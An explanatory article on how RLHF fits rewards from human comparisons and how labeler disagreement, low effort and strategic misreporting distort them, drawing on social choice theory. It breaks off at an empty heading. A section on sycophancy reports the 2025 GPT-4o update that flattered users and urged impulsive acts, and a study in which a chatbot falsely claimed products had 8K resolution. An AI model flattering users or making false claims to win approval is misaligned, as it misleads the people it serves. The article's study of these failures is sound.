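# How self-interested and differing human labelers distort the reward learned in RLHF, and how to correct it

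## How labelers' choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result but most people can recognise one, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply. People called labelers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Engineers fit a scoring function, called the reward, to those picks, then train the system to produce answers that score highly. For the best-known language models, the labelers are mostly professionals hired for the job.

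*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out the modern form of the method, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied it to summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to requests of all kinds. That last paper, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, established the recipe that most later work follows, and ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022.

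In 2026 human comparisons are one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training on such checks as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. In other areas a language model compares the answers, sometimes guided by a short list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which is far cheaper than hiring people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he updated in September 2026, reports that AI-generated preferences do about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". He puts a small contract for such data at around half a million dollars. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers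 rely heavily on RLHF and are not very open about how they do it.

Automatic checks don't cover tone, safety or helpfulness, so they complement human labels more than they replace them. AI judges are a closer substitute, but they leave open whose preferences the model learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that the preferences then trace back to whatever did the labeling instead of to a sample of people.

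### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers that labelers had written. The resulting model is called the reference policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. RLHF then proceeds in three steps.

First, labelers compare answers. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time across 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36.

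Second, engineers fit the reward. They need an assumption that links scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, a labeler picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Going the other way, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: if A wins 73% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in two players' Elo points estimates how often one beats the other. Only differences count. Adding 10 to the score of every answer changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

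The fit is by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed picks as probable as possible. In practice engineers minimise the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the answer the labeler picked and $y^{-}$ the other one. Suppose 100 labelers compare A with B and 73 pick A. The average loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.58 at a gap of 1, and back up to 0.67 at a gap of 2. The minimum lies at 0.99, exactly the log odds of 73 to 27. A real reward model isn't a table of such scores, of course. It is a language model with its last layer removed and a single numerical output put in its place, so that it also scores answers nobody has ever compared.

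Third, the policy trains against the reward. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the new policy $\pi$ gives. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward is reliable only for answers like those labelers compared. Without it, training tends to produce strange answers that score well but read badly.

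This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A's score is 1 higher. Between the two, the new policy gives A 73% of the time at $\tau = 1$, which matches the labelers' split, and more than 99% of the time at $\tau = 0.2$. A moderate majority among labelers can therefore turn into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor errors in the reward can grow in the same way.

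Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Its derivation uses the same choice formula and penalty, so the problems below also apply to it.

### The assumption of one shared reward

The choice formula has no term for who is choosing, and it treats every label as a noisy reading of a single function $r$. In one derivation, each labeler perceives the true score of each answer plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the answer that looks higher. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, this implies that all labelers have the same preferences and the same reliability. The pooled reward is the single function fitted to everybody's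 choices, regardless of who made them.

The assumption is reasonable for some tasks. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers on each pair of summaries, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Researchers agreed with each other between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparison was, and about 95% of the time when they had talked it over. Much of that disagreement looks like slips and loose standards, which pooling can reduce. If three independent labelers were each right 72% of the time, their majority would be right 81% of the time. The smaller gain in the study could just mean that the researchers also made mistakes and that some pairs were close to a toss-up. Summaries are also an easier case than most, since people mostly agree on what a summary is for.

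A designer can't tell from the agreement rate alone why labelers disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, four different populations would agree at about that rate. In the first, labelers share one set of values and each pick the better answer 84% of the time, with independent errors. In the second, 84% firmly prefer A and 16% firmly prefer B. In the third, everyone prefers A but flips a coin on a third of the comparisons. In the fourth, 16% prefer A but report B because they want to change the model. The pooled reward puts A ahead by about 1.6 or 1.7 in every case, but the designer should respond to the 16% differently in each.

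### Honest difference, saved effort and misreporting

Labelers can be honest and careful and still value different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and is trained on its customers' choices. Suppose 80% of customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward learned from everyone's choices then scores answers that mention the grant lower by $\ln 4$, about 1.4, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 to each low-income student and $-1$ to each of the others, whose attention it wastes. Including it would then raise average utility, the mean of how much each person values the answer, by $0.2 \times 10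 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. The learned reward doesn't reflect this because the comparisons record only which answer each person prefers, not how much is at stake for them.

Labelers can differ because of their instructions as well as their moral views. In one widely used dataset from Anthropic, some labelers were told to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both instructions and moral views as "hidden context", which affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives.

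Saved effort works differently. Reading two long answers properly is tiring, and a labeler on a fixed fee per comparison earns the same without doing it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this in two ways. In one, the labeler judges carefully on some fraction of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. In the other, a number $\beta$, the choice precision, multiplies the score gap:

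$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ the labeler chooses as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and with $\beta = 0$ the labeler chooses at random. In the coin-flip version, a labeler who picks A 73% of the time when fully careful, but is careful only half the time, picks A 61.5% of the time overall. This lowers the fitted reward gap from 1 to 0.47.

If every labeler is equally careless on everything, the damage is limited, because the reward gaps all shrink together and a smaller $\tau$ mostly makes up for it. Uneven carelessness does more damage. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the same labeler may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. If labelers read short chat replies but guess on long medical answers, the reward will be nearly the same for all the medical answers, and training will leave the policy's behavior there close to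 the reference policy's. Careless choices can also be biased rather than random. A labeler who saves time by always picking the longer answer pushes the reward toward longer answers.

Misreporting is when a labeler forms a judgment but gives a different label in order to change the trained model. (The term also covers false labels given for pay.) Suppose three labelers each compare every pair among four answers. Two of them rank the answers B, A, C, D, from best to worst, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. With honest labels, B wins 8 of its 9 comparisons and A wins 7, so the fitted reward puts B on top. If the third labeler instead reports B as the worst of the four, B's wins drop to 6 while A keeps its 7, so the fitted reward puts A on top, as that labeler wanted.

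*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under one published method for learning from several labelers, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, the labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including the labeler, actually cares about. The result comes from a mathematical model, and the paper's example of contractors slanting a language model toward their own views is hypothetical, so neither shows how often such manipulation happens.

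More data, the standard remedy for noisy labels, reduces random error but doesn't correct distortions in how labelers choose. With a true win rate of 73% between A and B, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.23 for 100 comparisons and about 0.02 for 10,000. But the estimate converges to whatever win rate the labelers produce. For the Pell Grant, that is 80% to 20% against, however many customers take part, as long as the mix of customers stays the same. For the half-careful labelers, it is 61.5%, so the gap converges to 0.47 instead of 1. For the misreporter, more data gives a precise estimate of preferences that nobody holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues carry out their whole analysis in the limit of infinite data, and the worst case of Kleine Buening and colleagues holds once the dataset is large enough.

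### Two bodies of theory

Economists and mathematicians studied versions of these problems long before language models existed. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision, as in an election. In RLHF, the labelers are the voters, the answers are the candidates, and the fitting procedure is the voting rule, even if no one chose it as one. The theory applies to honest disagreement, because it shows how different rules trade one group's wishes against another's, and to misreporting, because voters have always had reasons to vote tactically. The analogy is imperfect. Halpern and colleagues stress that an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of answers, of which labelers see a tiny sample. In addition, the trained policy's behaviour is what ultimately matters,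 and a reward with good properties doesn't guarantee a policy with the same ones.

In the principal-agent model, a principal (here the company) offers terms of pay, and an agent (the labeler) then decides how hard to work. The agent weighs the value of the pay against the effort, and the principal weighs the value of the data against the pay. Because the principal cannot observe the effort, the agent may take less care than the principal wants, a problem economists call moral hazard. A workable contract has to be good enough for the labeler to accept, and it has to make the level of care the company wants the labeler's own best choice.

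Liu, Cai and colleagues give two reasons why a company struggles to tell whether the people labeling data for its language model are taking care. First, two decent replies to a request for advice may have no correct ranking, unlike a photograph of a cat, which has a correct label, so an unusual choice is little evidence of low effort. Second, the company can't judge a labeler by how well the finished model performs, because training mixes that person's labels with data from many other sources, some of it written by AI. It has to look for evidence of care in the labels themselves, for instance by mixing in golden questions, which are comparisons whose answer is known and nearly certain.

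## Deciding what the reward should represent

A golden question needs a right answer, but for much of what a language model does, people disagree about what the right answer is, or whether there is one. So before checking any labels, the designer has to choose the intended objective, which is what the reward should measure.

Measuring how far a trained model falls short depends on the same choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a measure called distortion from voting theory. For one population of users, they compute the ratio

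$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the trained model delivers}}$$

and distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. "Best achievable" covers only policies that stay within the permitted distance of the reference policy.

The definition assumes that the goal is average utility. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 1. Always giving A yields an average utility of 0.40, while always giving B yields 0.70, so the ratio is 1.75. A designer who wants to give most people the answer they prefer would see no shortfall, since 60% prefer A. A designer who cares most about the worst-off group would compare the lowest values, 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B, and get a ratio of 5. If A is false, a designer who wants correct answers can ignore all these numbers.

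### Three roles for a labeler

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that published RLHF projects rely on three different ideas of the labelers' role, usually without stating which.

In the extension model, labelers stand in for designers who lack the time to judge everything themselves. The labeler's job is to pick what the designers would have picked, so disagreement counts as error. The company should recruit people who already judge as its designers do, test them against the designers' own labels, and correct those who dissent. It might naturally ask labelers, "Which best fits company policy?" InstructGPT is a clear case. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when choosing labelers. Because of this screening, InstructGPT's labelers probably agreed with each other more often (72.6%)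 than people picked at random would have.

In the evidence model, a label gives the designer information they don't already have, so a designer who disagrees with the labelers has a reason to reconsider. Whom the company should recruit and how it should treat disagreement depend on what the label is evidence of. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the company should recruit people who know about medication. When they disagree, somebody is wrong, and the majority can outvote a dissenter unless the dissenter is better informed. If the question is whether a community finds a word offensive, disagreement is part of the answer. The company should recruit either a representative sample, whose dissenters don't need correcting, or people who are unusually good at judging what the community thinks, and it should keep the percentages instead of rounding them to a majority.

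In the authority model, labelers' choices count because of who the labelers are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but a group might gain it if the company draws its members at random from the public and agrees to respect their decisions. Dissenters may be outvoted, but they are entitled to representation, and the company should not remove people for their views.

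Labelers can have real authority even if the company writes the instructions, chooses how to combine the labels and can end the contract. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies in much this way and then don't interfere with them. But an ordinary pool of contractors doesn't have such authority. As Rawat points out, pooling labels from an unrepresentative group optimizes some implicit rule for combining that group's preferences, which differ from society's.

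The choice of model also changes how golden questions can be used. Under the extension model, the known answer is the designers' answer. Under the authority model, a golden question on a contested issue would filter out people the company had promised to hear, but golden questions about things nobody disputes can still catch labelers who aren't reading.

Mixing the models can defeat the purpose. A company that recruits a representative sample to learn community standards, then drops everyone who disagrees with its designers, learns neither the community's standards nor the designers' well. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standard they should apply. Coyne suggests that labelers answering different questions may partly explain the low agreement rates in published work.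 This is plausible, but Coyne's paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test it experimentally.

Coyne advises splitting the task up and choosing a model for each quality. The company can decide on tone itself (extension), ask qualified people about doses (evidence of fact) and survey the community about offensiveness (evidence of opinion). Coyne applies the authority model to whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, even though who won is a matter of fact, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Separate pipelines cost more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality should count, which Coyne leaves open. A single pooled reward also weighs these qualities against one another, but the weighting is harder to see.

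### Average, worst-off or correct

The designer also needs a formula for the reward, which depends on the target. If the target is correctness, the number of people who favor each answer matters only as evidence of which is correct, and a true answer that most people dislike should still score higher than a false one they enjoy. If the target is people's welfare, the designer has to specify how one person's gain offsets another's loss.

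Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average utility is the same, but the first answer ranks higher under a rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off. It also ranks higher under Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities ($2 \times 2$ against $3 \times 1$).

The worst-off rule has a technical problem, which the Pell Grant example shows. In that example, 20% of students gain 10 from hearing about the grant and 80% lose 1. Bradley-Terry choices depend only on differences in score, so adding 20 to both scores for each high-income student would leave every choice equally likely. The table shows how this change affects the two rules.

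| Scores | Answer | Low-income students | High-income students | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mentions the grant | 10 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Original | Leaves it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-income scores raised by 20 | Mentions the grant | 10 | 19 | 17.2 | 10 |
| High-income scores raised by 20 | Leaves it out | 0 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Mentioning the grant scores 1.2 higher on average in both sets of scores. The worst-off rule favors mentioning it in one set and omitting it in the other, although no label could be used to distinguish the two sets.

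Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result. They divide people into user types, each with its own reward function $r_u$, and look for a single policy to serve everyone. They require that the combined reward rank the answers in the same order for every set of type rewards that fits the comparisons. Under mild conditions such as continuity, only an affine combination will do:

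$$f(r_1, \dots, r_k) = a + \sum_u w_u\, r_u$$

with fixed weights $w_u$. Comparisons leave each type's reward free up to a constant, so the ranking has to survive adding any constant to any type. The effect of moving from one answer to another can then depend only on the differences in each type's reward, which makes $f$ additive, and continuity makes it linear. (The exponential of the average would pass the same test, but it ranks answers just as the average does.)

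This excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare because comparisons lack the information they need, which is not a moral objection to them. It also doesn't require equal weights. Shirali and colleagues treat the plain average as the natural choice because other weights count people unequally, but they call the decision a social and policy question and allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

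Designers who want the worst-off rule have to set the zero points some other way, as does anyone using MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group with the lowest reward. One option is to measure each group's gain over a baseline answer, but the choice of baseline then largely determines which group the rule protects. With "leave it out" as the baseline, the rule protects high-income students from a loss of 1 even though each low-income student misses a gain of 10.

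Average utility requires comparing how strongly different people feel, a problem economists have argued over for generations. In the Bradley-Terry model, the only evidence of strength is how consistently a person chooses. Suppose one labeler picks A over B 88% of the time, a fitted reward gap of 2, and another picks B over A 73% of the time, a gap of 1. The average favors A by 0.5. But perhaps the first labeler feels no more strongly and just reads more carefully, with a choice precision $\beta$ of 2 instead of 1. Then both utility gaps are 1 and the average is a tie. Averaging the fitted rewards therefore gives careful labelers extra weight. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's utility is on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same $\beta$.

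Ignoring intensity isn't neutral, though. In the Pell Grant example, it means siding with the 80% who would rather not hear about the grant, however much the others lose. A designer who refuses to compare intensities would have to accept that result or find another reason to reject it. The worst-off rule also requires comparing people's welfare, since the designer must decide who is worst off. Of the three targets, only correctness avoids such comparisons, and it applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

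The information a company records with its labels limits which targets it can pursue later. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person gives one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, because both choose each answer 50% of the time. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart in models where utility is a linear function of known features of the answer (an assumption that also fixes the zero points of utility). It therefore makes sense to record which labels came from the same person. One of the corrected training losses from Shirali and colleagues also requires this. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness as an open question.

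### When people rate the moment

Sometimes labelers are honest and careful, but their labels measure the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI notes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It calls this an early assessment and says several changes may have played a part. It reports no test that removes one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the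 ratings contributed. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Users accurately reported whether they liked an answer, and many did. The mistake was to treat momentary approval as evidence of benefit. OpenAI's pre-release trial with a small number of users had the same weakness, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, though some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release, which it later called "the wrong call". *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down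 usually means that something went wrong.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when feedback comes after the consequences instead. Their main setting is a simulated shop where a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

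One experiment compared two ways of training chatbots, using a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of human judges. In ordinary RLHF, the judge compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulated what the customer would buy and how it turned out, and the judge then compared the conversations knowing the result. For Llama-2-7B trained with a separate reward model, immediate feedback produced a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18.

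Two hundred people then tried chatbots built on Llama-3-8B, half using each version. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterwards.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
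| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to avoid the worse chatbot. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Such a claim raises the customer's expectations and therefore the immediate rating, but it doesn't change the product's resolution, so hindsight feedback removes much of the incentive to make it.

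The participants were given their requirements and weren't spending their own money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real shopping. The remedy also needs an outcome that shows which judgment was right, which a purchase has but a dispute about tone or politics often lacks. Asking a labeler again a week later would test whether a preference is stable, but it wouldn't show which side was right.

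### One split, read three ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. Answer A gives the dose on the packet, with a warning. Answer B declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. Seven of ten labelers pick A.

Under the extension model, the designers look up their policy. If the policy is to give the packet dose, three labelers made a mistake and the training label is A. If it is to refer people to a pharmacist, seven made a mistake and the label is B. The 70% majority does not affect the label, though a split like this suggests that the instructions need rewriting.

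Suppose seven of ten labelers prefer answer A, three prefer B, and the question is which answer leads to less harm. Under the evidence model, if the two answers start out equally likely to be right and each labeler is independently right 70% of the time, the odds in favor of A are $(0.7/0.3)^{7-3}$, or about 30 to 1, so the designer should be 97% sure of A. But if the three dissenters are pharmacists who are right 90% of the time and the other seven are right 60% of the time, the odds become $9^3/1.5^7$, or about 43 to 1 in favor of B. If the question is instead which answer the public would want, the estimated share preferring A is 70%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, and the designer should survey roughly a thousand randomly chosen people to reduce that error to 1.4 points.

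Under the authority model, the company should first check whether these ten people have any claim to represent the users. If they do, majority rule gives everyone A. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when the losers have a chance to win on other issues, so the company should also check whether the same three people keep losing. The group might instead prefer a proportional rule, under which the chatbot gives A 70% of the time. The pooled reward puts A ahead by 0.85 under either rule. As with the earlier 73% majority, a penalty weight $\tau$ of 1 would reproduce the labelers' split, and a $\tau$ of 0.2 would come close to majority rule. The engineer who sets $\tau$ therefore chooses the rule unless the group does.

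## Predicting what a pooled reward does with honest disagreement

The pooled reward favors the answer more labelers pick when a prompt has only two answers. But with three or more, it can favor an answer that would lose a direct vote to another, even with unlimited data from honest, careful labelers.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B always beats C. If labelers see each pair equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives B a score of 1.55, A a score of 1.24 and C a score of 0. The model therefore ranks B first, although most labelers prefer A to B.

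### Why the score follows the share of wins

Take a single prompt, and suppose the two answers in each comparison are independent draws from one distribution $\mu$, so that $\mu(z)$ is how often answer $z$ turns up. Let $p(y \succ z)$ be the share of choices that go to $y$ when labelers compare $y$ with $z$, and count an answer compared with itself as a tie, $\tfrac12$. The Borda score is

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, p(y \succ z)$$

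With unlimited data, the average logistic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} \mu(y)\,\mu(z)\; p(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

Assume that every answer has its own score, which the fit can move freely. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so changing the score of one answer $y$ changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \mu(y) \sum_z \mu(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - p(y \succ z)\Big]$$

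At the best fit this is zero for every answer, which gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is how often $y$ actually wins, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts it will win. The fit therefore matches each answer's overall win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each other answer. In the example, the fitted scores predict that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. The true rate is 60% against each, which is also the average of the two predictions.

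The right side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every answer and increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ is increasing. Since $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win totals to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early versions assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and co-authors published the general ranking result in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved it for RLHF with labelers who differ. Their version adds a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise the score of an answer that wins every comparison would grow without bound.

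The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers. B does well in the example because nobody puts it last, while 40% of labelers put A last. This can help a model that has to serve everyone, but Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that such rules favor bland answers over distinctive ones. The rule also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, as the labeler who buried answer B did earlier.

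Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because one set of parameters has to score them all. As a result, they can override even a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward can depend only on length. Every labeler prefers a 100-word answer to a padded 110-word version, and prefers a thorough 500-word answer to both. The comparisons with the long answer dominate the loss, so the best fit rewards length and scores the padded answer above the unpadded one. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that such failures exist for essentially any convex loss when the reward is linear in fixed features. A large neural network is far more flexible than a one-feature model, so the Borda result describes it better than this example might suggest, but still only approximately.

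### Majority labels and the pool of answers

Many developers collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Even if the aim is only to remove noise, this changes the voting rule. The fitted reward now follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example, A wins two such votes, B wins one and C none, so A now comes first.

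Whether this is an improvement depends on utilities that the labels don't show. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, while the 40% value them at 0, 0.6 and 0.5. Average utility is 0.60 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.20 for C. The majority favors the answer with the higher average utility in all three pairs, but the ordinary fit ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Keeping only majority labels fixes this case, but it would do harm wherever a minority has much more at stake.

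The ordinary fit also depends on which answers labelers see. B leads A only because it does better against C. By the Borda formula, B leads when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers in the pool, and A leads when C makes up less. A developer who removes some weak answers from the pool can therefore reverse the order of the two good ones, even though no labeler has changed their mind.

Near-duplicates have the same effect, and language models often produce them by paraphrasing one answer. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors, which requires choosing a measure of distance between answers. It then weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. Answers in a crowded region get less weight, so an extra paraphrase barely changes the scores.

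### The Pell Grant with noisy choices

In the earlier college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant raised average utility by 1.2 but won only 20% of comparisons, because students always chose the answer they preferred. The Bradley-Terry model assumes noisier choices, with more mistakes when less is at stake. With choice precision $\beta = 1$, the high-income 80% of students, who lose 1, pick the answer with the grant $\sigma(-1) = 26.9\%$ of the time, and the low-income 20%, who gain 10, pick it $\sigma(10) = 99.995\%$ of the time. Overall it wins

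$$0.8 \times 0.269 + 0.2 \times 1.000 = 41.5\%$$

of comparisons, and the fitted gap is $\ln(0.415/0.585) = -0.34$. The noise has brought the gap closer to zero than the earlier $-1.4$, but the sign is still wrong. If the reference policy mentions the grant half the time, training at $\tau = 1$ leaves a chatbot that mentions it 41.5% of the time, as if it asked a randomly drawn student on each occasion. At $\tau = 0.2$, it mentions the grant 15% of the time.

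Once a labeler's preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes the fitted reward. A low-income student who gains 10 already picks the grant almost every time, so raising the gain to 1,000 would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the win rate. Lowering it to 4 would cut the average utility of the information from 1.2 to zero, but would move the fitted gap only from $-0.34$ to $-0.36$. If each high-income student loses more than about 0.51, the grant cannot win, however much the minority gains.

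More precise labelers make the result worse, as the table shows for the same students.

| Choice precision $\beta$ | Share of choices for the answer with the grant | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6% | +0.11 |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| 2 | 29.5% | −0.87 |
| No noise | 20.0% | −1.39 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the sign is right because high-income students, who care little, choose almost at random, while low-income students still lean clearly toward the grant. These mistakes carry information about what is at stake. Random answers from a labeler who isn't reading don't, and they would pull the 20% toward 50% but never past it.

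Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when choices have no noise, an answer's Borda score is its average percentile across labelers, where each labeler ranks all the answers by their own utility. The score therefore ignores how strongly each labeler prefers an answer. A student whose college plans depend on the information and a student who finds it only marginally the best answer both rank it at the top, and both count the same. This protects the reward from a few people with extreme preferences, which they point out can be valuable, but in the Pell Grant case it hides the people who most need help.

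Disagreement also shrinks the learned reward gap between two options when the reward ranks them correctly. If everyone values A over B by 1, A wins 73% of comparisons. If half value A over B by 3 and the other half value B over A by 1, the average gap is still 1, but A wins only 61% and the fitted gap is 0.45. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) credits Shirali and colleagues with a related result, in which a variance term that depends on the spread of preferences separates pooled RLHF from a method based on the average of individual choice probabilities.

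### When the order comes out right

A reward fitted to pooled labels can still rank answers in order of their average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual distributions, it does so if labelers' deviations from each answer's average utility are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Deviations caused by a labeler's passing mood or slight misreading could plausibly meet this condition.

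When people's circumstances differ, they usually disagree more about some answers than others. For the answer that mentions the grant, the deviations from the average are $+8.8$ for low-income students and $-2.2$ for the rest. For the answer that leaves it out, they are all zero. A company deciding whether to trust a pooled reward should therefore check whether some answers divide people much more than others. One way to look for such answers is Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which fits a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score.

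### Opposite populations, identical data

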